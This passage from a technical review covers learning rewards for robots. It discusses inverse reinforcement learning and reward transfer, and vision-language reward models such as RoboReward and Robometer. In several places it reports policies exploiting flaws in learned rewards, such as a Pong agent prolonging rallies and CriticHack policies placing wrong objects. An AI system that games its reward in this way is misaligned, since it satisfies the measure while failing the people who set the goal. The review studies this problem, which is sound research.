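The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant. Adding a constant does not change the best policy, as long as the agent cannot make an attempt shorter or longer. The AIRL paper also proves a converse, that a reward that works under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state. Its proof that AIRL finds the true reward assumes that the environment has no randomness.

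The linking condition rules out an ambiguity in the learned reward. If the agent has to return to the hallway after every visit to a room, it spends every other step there whatever it does, so its behaviour cannot show how much the hallway is worth compared with the rooms. The learned reward could be far too high for the hallway without changing the best policy. In a new building where the agent can wait in the hallway, an agent maximising that reward would stay there forever. A "wait" action in the training environment would prevent this, because the hallway would then lead to itself as well as to both rooms.

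#### Moving walls and missing legs

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by freezing the learned reward and training new policies on it under new dynamics. In a small maze, they moved a wall so the agent had to go around the right side instead of the left. The agent reached the goal consistently only when AIRL learned a reward that depended only on the state. When the reward could also depend on actions, the agent took the old path, which the wall now blocked.

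The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The demonstrations showed it running forwards on four working legs. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to move differently. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Policy for the damaged robot | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
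| New policy trained on an earlier method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the undamaged robot | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. Nobody had demonstrated crawling, so this is a success for transfer, but the robot scored only about 40% of what it did when trained on the true reward.

Leaving actions out of the reward also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On a standard running task with a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could reward actions and 1,811 for the demonstrator. A state-only reward cannot express a goal such as using little force. It would also be wrong in the hallway if the demonstrator did care about the left button, perhaps because the right one was about to break.

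Several later studies found that rewards learned with AIRL transferred poorly, and attributed this to idealised assumptions such as the linking condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), which cites these studies, argues that the assumptions are not to blame. It shows that a related condition on the dynamics almost always holds in very large environments with randomly chosen transition probabilities. However, such random dynamics allow jumps between nearly any two states, which a robot arm cannot make, so the result is weak evidence about robots.

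Zhang and colleagues instead blame the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then training the new policy with one that reuses old data. They report that this combination transfers significantly better. If so, the choice of algorithm can affect the quality of the inferred reward as well as how well a policy trains on it.

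### Demonstrations in several environments

The other way to rule out the button reward is to watch someone in both layouts. Earlier theoretical work showed that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions. This requires that any change to the reward, other than adding a constant, would change the demonstrators' policy in at least one of the environments. But this work assumed that the program has the demonstrators' exact policies.

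Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the condition is not enough when the number of demonstrations is limited. In their example, an agent presses buttons as it moves between two rooms, only one of which gives a reward. In the first environment, the buttons do nothing. In the second, one button in one room has a small effect β on where the agent goes next. This satisfies the condition for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, a maximum-entropy demonstrator presses the worse button about 49.8% of the time instead of 50%, and distinguishing this from chance would take roughly 200,000 presses in that room. Until then, the opposite reward fits the data almost as well, and an agent trained on it does very badly once its buttons work.

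The environments therefore have to be different enough, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference as an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that behaviour cannot reveal form a flat space, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions. Adding a constant to the reward is one of these changes in every environment, so the spaces for any two environments share that direction. The angle θ is the smallest angle between the two spaces after setting that direction aside. If θ is close to zero, some harmful change is nearly invisible in both environments, whereas if θ is large, a harmful change that goes unnoticed in one shows up in the other.

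Their main theorem bounds the loss in any new environment:

loss ≤ ε / (c × sin²(θ/2))

Here ε is how far the demonstrators are from optimal under the learned reward, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. When the angle θ shrinks from 90 degrees to 10 degrees, sin²(θ/2) falls from 0.5 to 0.0076, which makes the bound 66 times worse.

The guarantee is hard to use as a practical estimate because its constant can be extremely unfavourable. For the usual maximum-entropy model with four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst case. In their experiments with grid worlds where wind pushed the agent in different directions, the learned reward transferred better, as expected, when stronger winds made the two training environments more different. One of the test environments had no wind but reassigned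 the agent's movement actions, much like swapping the rooms.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones with a limited loss. Their result limits how large the rewards can be, which is why it is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that there is no guarantee even for tiny changes. In the corridor example, a change of 0.01 in the discount factor mattered because the hidden term was 1,000 points. With a hidden term of 1 point, the same change would shift the return by only 0.01. Anyone who can put a sensible limit on the size of the reward can therefore expect some transfer to similar environments.

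#### Choosing where to demonstrate

Demonstrations take a person's time, while a lab can often change an object's weight or starting position quite easily. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the program select the environment for the next demonstration. The program first cycles through all the available environments to get a usable estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment where behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

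They prove that, after this initial phase, the bound on the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments there are to choose from, although the length of the initial phase does. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, so the only remedy is to add a different environment.

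In a test with 100 random mazes, the program did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The "up to five times fewer" in the paper's summary comes from this result, which used a version that skipped the initial phase the theorem requires. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations.

The program often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, a maximum-entropy demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another. A person would probably not think to choose an unsolvable maze, and might not be willing to demonstrate random wandering in one.

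Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The training sets contained ten environments, which differed from each other either to a similar degree or unevenly. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Program chooses, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Program chooses, with initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
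| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the differences were similar, having several environments mattered much more than choosing them carefully. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, the opposite of what the old claim about transferable rewards would suggest.

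All these environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the demonstrators were programs that followed the maximum-entropy model. The method also assumes that the demonstrator's level of randomness is known, although Villin and colleagues show that an error in the assumed level adds only a proportional error to the result.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when the user already knows where the robot will work, it helps to account for that environment while estimating the reward, instead of learning the reward first and transferring it afterwards. According to Villin and colleagues, this method's guarantee requires demonstrations that cover the situations the robot will meet in the new environment.

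### Places nobody demonstrated

The transfer theorems compare environments that have the same states. A robot also encounters situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the inferred reward may be little more than a guess.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a point has to move to the centre of a square. Four demonstrations approach the centre from four directions. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. A new policy that started between the arms of the X got almost no guidance. On average, it ended 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.08 when it started where the demonstrations had.

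The X-shaped reward still marked the correct goal, the centre, where its arms cross. With three times as much training, the new policy got within 0.08 of it. The reward had overfitted to the demonstrations and was nearly sparse elsewhere, so much of the benefit of a dense reward was lost.

The method that Szot and colleagues propose, also called BC-IRL, judges a reward by what it teaches:

1. The policy explores and takes one training step on the current reward.
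2. The program compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's actions in the same states.
3. It calculates how a small change to the reward would have changed the training step, and adjusts the reward so that the step would have brought the policy closer to the demonstrator.

The policy explores places the demonstrator never visited, so the reward has to give useful guidance there too. In the example with the point, BC-IRL learned a reward that rises steadily towards the centre from every side. New policies trained on this reward ended 0.04 from the goal, even when they started from new positions.

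A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a cube with sides of 20 centimetres, and the tests used larger cubes, the largest with about 21 times the volume.

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on BC-IRL's reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
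| BC-IRL's original policy, no new training | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Behavioural cloning, no new training | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the 40-centimetre cube, training a new policy on either reward worked much better than reusing an old policy. This supports the case for transferring rewards, though the new policies were also trained in the larger cube. In the 55-centimetre cube, policies trained on AIRL's reward did no better than behavioural cloning. Training on BC-IRL's reward still helped, but the success rate varied considerably over the three runs.

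These goals are new in a limited sense. Each one is a target position, so the same reward can cover them all. A reward that BC-IRL learned from demonstrations of reaching would not help the arm open a drawer.

### New objects and the demonstrator's intent

New objects create the same problem as the hallway. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup around a laptop. The robot could infer "stay away from laptops" or "keep liquids away from electronics". Both rules fit the demonstration, but only the second applies to a glass of water near a phone. Demonstrations with other objects would distinguish the two rules, as demonstrations in the swapped layout do in the hallway.

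*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead uses a language model's common sense. The system first learns a reward from demonstrations as usual. GPT-4o then receives descriptions of the demonstrations and of some less desirable attempts, and writes a short statement of what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o identifies which object from the demonstrations plays the same role. If the robot learned by packing a paintbrush and now sees modelling clay, the system treats the clay as a paintbrush and applies the old reward unchanged. It treats irrelevant objects as distractions.

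The inferred intent matters because other kinds of similarity can be misleading. An image-recognition model may match a paintbrush with a dish scrubber because they look alike, and a text model may match it with a toothbrush because their names are alike. Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with these alternatives on four simulated tasks with over 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward scored the better of two attempts higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. A version in which GPT-4o matched objects without first inferring an intent also did worse than GIFT.

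This is much weaker evidence than a retraining test, because the researchers compared existing attempts and did not train a policy that could exploit mistakes in the reward. On a real robot arm, they scored sets of four possible movements, each with a different object. GIFT gave the highest score to the movement with the modelling clay when the person wanted art supplies, and to the one with a phone when the person wanted to store valuables.

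The language model can also infer the wrong intent. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", but modelling clay belongs in the bag only under the first. GIFT does not estimate its confidence or ask the user which intent is correct. It also received the names of the objects, so having to recognise them from camera images could add errors.

### What a new goal costs

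Someone usually has to record new demonstrations for a new kind of goal. GIFT can apply "pack art supplies" to new art supplies, but if the owner wants to pack books instead, the robot needs a demonstration of that or some other form of instruction.

The number of demonstrations varies widely between studies. Szot and colleagues used between 1 and 100 for each task, and Fu and colleagues used 50 for each of their standard benchmarks. Villin and colleagues used up to 100, spread over several environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used between 1,000 and a million for each of two demonstrators, which was possible only because the demonstrators were programs. In many of these experiments, the demonstrations came from a policy already trained on the true reward, which a user who needed to infer a reward would not have.

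Learning and reusing a reward also takes computation. In the example with the point, learning the reward took 5 million steps of experience, and the researchers allowed another 5 million to train each new policy on it. Learning from several environments requires training a policy for each of them every time the reward changes.

Behavioural cloning can also learn from demonstrations of a new goal, without inferring a reward. Inferring a reward is worth the extra work mainly when the robot will have to pursue the goal under conditions that differ from those in the demonstrations. To teach the robot to open the upper drawer, the owner would have to demonstrate it several times, preferably on cabinets that vary in the same ways as those the robot will encounter later.

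## General reward models for robots, tested on new tasks and new robots

With a general reward model, the owner of the robot arm only has to type an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer". A vision-language model, trained on images or video together with text, takes this instruction and the arm's camera images and returns a number for how much of the task is done, or for whether it is finished. To change the goal to opening the upper drawer, the owner replaces one word of the instruction.

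LIV already worked roughly this way for kitchen tasks in 2023. Newer models start from much larger networks, and their developers want one model to cover any task and any robot. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained networks to evaluate robots.

The simplest general reward models need no robot data. As Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROBOMETER*, a method called TOPReward prompts a general model to judge whether a video shows the task being completed. As with a success classifier, the reward is the logarithm of a probability, in this case the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true". Another method, GVL, prompts the model for a completion percentage for each frame. It shuffles the frames first, because a model that received them in order could simply raise the percentage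 with each frame.

### Making failures out of successes

Most developers also train their model on recordings of robots. Nearly all of these recordings show successes, because labs make them to teach robots by example. A reward model trained only on successes could give every video the top score and never be wrong during training. Real failures are scarcer, and someone has to judge how far the robot got in each one, so developers create examples of failure from videos of successes.

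Suppose a ten-second video shows an arm opening the middle drawer. There are three common ways to turn it into a failure:

| Method | Video | Instruction | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Unchanged | "Put the mug in the sink" | No progress |
| Clipping | Stops after four seconds, with the gripper at the handle | Unchanged | A little progress |
| Rewinding | Plays to the end, then backwards | Unchanged | Rises, then falls |

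Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used relabelling and clipping, and scored videos from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). To relabel a video, they had a vision-language model describe it in detail and language models propose instructions that it would fulfil only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, for example, "place pepper in the shelf" counts as partial progress and "clean the pot on the stove" as none. A final check discards examples whose score doesn't fit the video. This is the reverse of hindsight relabelling, because it turns successes into failures. This process is too slow to run while a robot learns, so they trained a smaller model on its output, also called RoboReward, that gives a score in one step.

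Synthetic failures differ from real ones in ways that could matter. A mug slipping out of a gripper doesn't look like a video played in reverse. A relabelled instruction usually describes another task, whereas a real robot often does the right task but gets one detail wrong, such as putting the mug in the upper drawer instead of the middle one. Liang, Lin and colleagues make both points, and add that synthetic failures underrepresent subtle errors of quality and safety.

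Two models from mid-2026 take other approaches. *DenseReward* (2026) creates failures in a simulator, where a program can produce collisions, missed grasps, dropped objects and recoveries without anyone labelling them. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) learns only from successful demonstrations. It predicts how its internal representation of the scene should change next, and bases the reward on whether the actual change has the right direction and size. An arm that overshoots or stalls therefore loses reward even when the latest image looks like progress.

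### Two ways to score a reward model

The two main RoboReward and Robometer results use different measures. Mean error is the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. Ranking agreement, or Kendall's tau, applies the formula from the Lunar Lander study (pairs in the right order minus pairs in the wrong order, divided by the total) to all pairs of attempts at the same task. Here are two imaginary models scoring three attempts to open a drawer:

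| Attempt | Correct score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the handle | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Opens the drawer halfway | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Opens the drawer fully | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Mean error** | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Ranking agreement** | | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Both models' scores are off by one point on average. Model A scores poor attempts too high, but an arm trained on its scores would still learn to open the drawer, whereas one trained on Model B's scores would learn to stop halfway.

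#### RoboReward and mean error

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of 14 embodiments (robot bodies, each with its own arm, gripper and sensors). Each video was labelled with a score from 1 to 5, which a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest mean error, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini had 0.691, GPT-5 had 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, had 0.906. If the labels were spread evenly over the five scores, a model that always answered 3 would have a mean error of 1.2.

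Errors varied widely around these averages. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one lab's recordings and 1.366 on another's, and RoboReward's reached 1.394 on a two-armed robot. An owner therefore can't tell from the average whether a model will work on their robot. The test used instructions that were not in the training data, but the training and test videos came from the same collections, so it measures generalisation to new instructions better than to new robots.

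The researchers trained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on different data to test how much the manufactured failures helped. RoboArena, in the last column, is a set of human-scored robot trials with real failures.

| Training data | Mean error, all videos | Mean error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original vision-language model | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
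| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without manufactured failures made the model worse than no training, presumably because it had learned to predict success. But outside RoboArena, the failures in the test came from the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training data. On RoboArena's real failures, adding manufactured failures to the training data made almost no difference. The experiment is clear evidence that manufactured failures help a model recognise other manufactured failures, but much weaker evidence that they help it recognise real failures on a robot for which it has no real failures to learn from.

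#### Robometer and ranking agreement

Robometer can also learn from real failures that nobody has scored. Its developers collected over a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, along with videos of people, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three losses:

- The progress loss applies to successful videos and treats elapsed time as progress. The second of eight frames should score 0.25, and the last should score 1.
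- The preference loss applies to pairs of videos. The model estimates the probability that one fulfils the instruction better than the other. If it gives the better video 80%, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If it gives it 20%, the loss is 1.61.
- The success loss trains a separate output that should be 1 when the task is finished and 0 before that.

The preference loss allows training on failed attempts that have no scores. A failed attempt is paired with a successful one, and the label records only that the successful one was better, so nobody has to decide whether an arm that dropped the mug got 40% or 60% of the way. Other pairs compare a video with one of a different task or with a rewound copy of itself.

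For the test, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded 976 new videos at three institutions. The videos cover six embodiments, counting human hands as one, and three of the six were not in Robometer's training data. Robometer reached a ranking agreement of 0.64. The smaller RoboReward model was second with 0.50, while GVL reached 0.19 and TOPReward 0.13. Ignoring ties, 0.64 means 82% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%.

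Part of the gain comes from the training method. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it still reached 0.55. When they used their own data but only the progress and success losses, it reached 0.31. Adding preferences between manufactured examples raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it further to 0.64.

The same models look much better on another common measure, the correlation between a model's score and elapsed time in successful videos. The correlation was 0.94 for Robometer and 0.88 for RoboReward. But a score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1 whatever the video showed, so this measure can't show whether a reward falls when the robot loses progress.

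### Dropped objects and wrong destinations

Liang, Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test of lost progress in November 2026. They used 1,117 videos of real robots, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. Annotators had marked when each part of a task was completed or undone. The researchers compared 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and recent general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

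The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. When attempts at a task differed in how much they completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time. A random choice would be right less than half the time. Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, did as well as GPT-6.1 Sol. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random sample of the same size. TOPReward chose the most complete attempt less often than chance.

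None of the evaluators reliably tracked progress from second to second. The table shows how some handled moments when the robot lost progress.

| Evaluator | Share of losses it detected | Share of its reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in order | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the frames in order | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two frames at a time | 36% | 33% |
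| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given two frames at a time | 38% | 29% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), with several cameras | 57% | 22% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward's five scores are too coarse to register most changes. Most other specialised models registered many losses of progress that never happened. The reported rates imply that about nine in ten of the scored changes were improvements. A program that always answered "progress" would therefore have been right more often than any of the 27 evaluators, despite being useless as a reward.

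The general models registered a loss of progress much more often than usual after a robot dropped something, but hardly more often than usual after it put an object in the wrong place. The specialised models detected more wrong placements, but each still missed at least half of them. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. A policy can exploit this. In CriticHack, a benchmark mentioned in the survey, training on a frozen learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of attempts with the wrong object.

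Camera views also limit these evaluators. If the gripper blocks the view of the drawer, the correct output is "cannot tell", but none of the tested evaluators could give it. When no view showed the task, most evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. Extra cameras helped models that had a separate input for each one. These models did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a good view alone.

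### Checking against a known reward

In a simulator, researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one. Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, did this for a robot that picks up an object and places it in a container. They compared four rewards on a successful attempt in a scene with a new combination of objects:

- a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's state
- a small separate network that predicts the hand-written reward from images
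- an extra output on a video-prediction model, which also predicts the hand-written reward
- the researchers' own reward, which uses a video-prediction model to generate a picture of the finished task from the instruction, then measures how closely the camera's view resembles it

The rule kept working in the new scene because it uses positions and doesn't depend on what the objects look like. The researchers' own reward also kept working. The two networks that had learned to predict the hand-written reward got worse, and the small separate one did worst.

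This evidence is thin because it consists of the reward curves for one successful attempt, so it doesn't show whether any of the rewards would have rejected a failure. The two that degraded were also the researchers' adaptations of other groups' designs. The rule's success is unsurprising because a hand-written reward is exact where the state is known, but a correct reward did not make the policy general. A large policy trained with the rule in its original scene picked and placed objects 92.5% of the time in that scene, but only 54.5% of the time in new ones. A policy trained inside the video-prediction model reached 84.1% in new scenes, but that training used more scenes as well as a different reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

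In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tested a new task instead of a new scene. They trained a small network to rank states in the same order as the hand-written rewards for 24 simulated tasks, using two camera images and a written instruction. Rephrasing the instruction hardly affected the network's accuracy. They then tested it on closing a drawer, a task it had not trained on, although it had learned to score opening one.

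| | Opening (in training data) | Closing (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states in the right order | 93% | 51% |
| Ranking agreement within an attempt | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| The same, for expert attempts only | 0.94 | 0.72 |

An accuracy of 51% on pairs is no better than guessing. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the true reward for closing, which is almost always zero until the drawer is shut, while their network predicted gradual progress. That explains some of the drop, and the result for expert attempts suggests that the network captured part of the new task. But it was least reliable on the unskilled movements that an untrained arm makes when it starts learning.

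More encouragingly, Krack and colleagues kept the simulator's true success signal and added the network's output as potential-based shaping, so a mistake by the network should slow learning without changing the goal. (This isn't strictly guaranteed, because two states with different chances of success can look the same to a camera.) They trained policies from scratch on eight tasks from the training set. With this reward, the policies learned several tasks that they could not learn from the success signal alone, although no reward, including the simulator's dense one, was enough for the assembly task. They did not train policies on the new task. The method also requires a reliable success signal, which an owner who types a sentence describing a new goal may not have.

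### Improving a policy that already works a little

The best results on real robots come from improving an existing policy. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that had learned many tasks from demonstrations but did poorly on the two they chose. They used DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the old policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it, since different noise produces different movements. A human, RoboReward or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored each attempt after it ended. Neither task was in RoboReward's training data.

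| | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward as the reward | 50% | 80% |
| Human reward | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials per entry, the difference between 80% and 90% could easily be chance, but the improvement over the original policy is unlikely to be. The robot's owner got most of the benefit of a human judge without having to watch every attempt.

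Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used the same algorithm on a different robot. In at most 45 minutes of training, Robometer's reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70%, while the policy trained with RoboReward stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because it was designed to score finished attempts and here it was also used to detect when an attempt was finished. A person still had to put the objects back between attempts.

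Other groups have found smaller differences between these models. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one vision-language model, one to estimate progress, one to judge whether the task is complete, and one to compare two frames. They then used several reward models to improve a policy on simulated tasks absent from their own training data.

| Reward | Success rate after training |
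|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress version | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The entire range, from the original policy to the one trained with the simulator's reward, is only five percentage points, and Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, so the order could well change if the experiment were repeated. Even so, two of the general rewards did not improve the policy. Adding together the three versions of Wu and colleagues' reward also gave a worse result than using any one of them alone.

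In their tests on real robots, the researchers used the reward model to select recordings for the policy to imitate, rather than training the policy by trial and error. The original policy made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward model scored the recordings afterwards. The researchers discarded the poor attempts, cut some of the better ones off after their highest-scoring point, and trained the policy to imitate what was left, with extra copies of the best. Success rates rose on all four tasks, by between 12 and 80 percentage points. When the original vision-language model scored the same recordings without the extra training on robots, success rates rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, including a drop from 47% to 18% on opening a drawer. Selecting recordings may be a safer way to use an imperfect reward model, because it gives the policy little opportunity to exploit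 the model's mistakes.

### Learning from scratch

Training a policy from scratch is a harder test of a reward model. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained new policies on 75 simulated tasks with each of several rewards. The reward models stayed frozen and the simulators measured true performance, so this was in effect a large retraining test.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
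| RoboStep | 49.0% |
| SOLE-R1 | 11.8% |
| Sparse reward for true success | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models, progress version | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

Some tasks with cloth and liquids allow negative scores, so the scores are not pure success rates, but the gap is still very large. Four of the five general reward models did worse than a sparse reward, which gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. Robometer scored lowest, although it had raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 85%.

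The difference in starting points probably explains much of this. A pretrained policy already reaches for objects and grips them, so its attempts resemble the reward model's training videos, and the model only has to identify the better attempts. An untrained policy starts with flailing movements that look nothing like those videos. These movements are all almost equally useless, so small errors in the scores can outweigh the differences between them.

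Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, however, trained a version of Robometer on simulated tasks and used it to train new policies from scratch on two other tasks in the same simulator. The policies learned two to four times as fast as with a sparse reward. But the reward model had already been trained in that simulator, and the researchers had picked tasks that policies could eventually learn from a sparse reward. General reward models might therefore work for untrained policies when the surroundings are similar enough to those the reward model was trained on.

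In RoboStep itself, GPT-5.5 splits each task into steps and writes a dense reward for each one as code. For the mug task, the steps might be to grip the mug, carry it to the drawer, release it and close the drawer. While the arm practises, a smaller vision-language model checks only whether the current step is complete. If it is, the arm receives a bonus and the program switches to the next step's reward.

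This is partly a return to hand-written rewards, except that a language model writes them. The code reads positions from the simulator, which the other reward models in the table couldn't do. RoboStep also got up to five rounds of repairs on tasks where it did badly. Its higher score is therefore good evidence for the combined method, but not for using vision-language models alone as judges.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the judge's answers to measure their effect. With a perfect judge, policies succeeded 94% of the time on a set of simulated tasks. Success fell to 66% when the judge rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 22% when it accepted 30% of incomplete ones. The judge can still accept a wrongly rejected step a moment later, but a wrongly accepted step earns a reward and moves the arm on to a step it isn't ready for. Success classifiers have the same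 asymmetry, so if a developer has to choose, a strict judge is better than a lenient one.

### New goals, new robots and the data behind them

The evidence that these models generalise is strongest for new instructions, as long as the task is short and the robot can already do it some of the time. RoboReward and Robometer both improved policies on real robots for tasks outside their training data. For new robots, the main evidence comes from Robometer, which ranked attempts well on a test where half of the embodiments were new to it. It was also tested on two tasks with a small robot arm of a type missing from its training data. Policies trained with its rewards on a fixed set of good and clumsy recordings succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. Nobody has shown that any of these models can reliably train a policy from scratch on an arbitrary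 new task.

The owner types one sentence, but only because somebody else has collected the data.

| Reward model | Training data |
|---|---|
| Robometer | Over a million recordings from 21 robot platforms and from people |
| RoboScape-R | Over 300,000 simulated recordings of four tasks |
| RoboReward | 45,072 videos with scores, many of them manufactured failures |
| Large Reward Models | Samples from 24 collections of robot, human and simulated recordings |
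| Rewarding DINO | 770 simulated recordings of 24 tasks, with the true reward at every step |

These numbers are hard to compare because a recording with a true reward at every step contains much more information than a video with one score. But once someone has trained a general reward model, others can reuse it for many goals, whereas the 80 photographs that Singh and colleagues took for a task were useful only for that task.

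Some owners will still need recordings of their own. Robometer's ranking agreement was 0.44 on a collection of robot failures that was new to it, and rose to 0.80 after further training on about 11,000 recordings from that collection. An unspecialised vision-language model reached only 0.10 after the same training, so the million recordings Robometer had already learned from helped, even though they weren't enough on their own. *SARM2* (2026) argues that the unadapted scores of general models are too coarse to guide every step, and that adapting such large models is expensive. It instead proposes a smaller model that divides tasks into stages using a shared vocabulary of basic actions, so that several tasks can use the same stage detector.

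Running a reward model also takes time. On one graphics processor, Wu and colleagues' progress model took about 0.36 seconds per answer, and the version that compares two frames took seven seconds because it writes out its reasoning first. They therefore computed a score only once every ten steps and reused it in between. Computing it every five steps did not help. The formula 5x − d takes a few millionths of a second at most, but it requires measurements of x and d.

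## Why a reward that scores well on test data can train the wrong behaviour

Developers usually test a learned reward on recordings held out of its training data. But a policy that trains on the reward soon produces behaviour that none of those recordings show, and it repeats whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Researchers saw this problem early with rewards learned from people's comparisons.

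### Learning from comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari video-game players on people's choices between short clips. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy practised, with the current reward model supplying its rewards.
2. A program selected pairs of clips from the policy's attempts, and a person picked the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, which changed the policy's rewards.

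On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a game required about five hours of a person's time. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. That is probably much less work than writing code that rewards a good backflip, but each new goal needs its own comparisons and training run.

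The comparisons also have to continue while the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when the comparisons stop after a successful training run. They trained reward models for nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. In most experiments a program made the comparisons using the game's real score. They then froze the best reward model for each game and trained a new agent on it.

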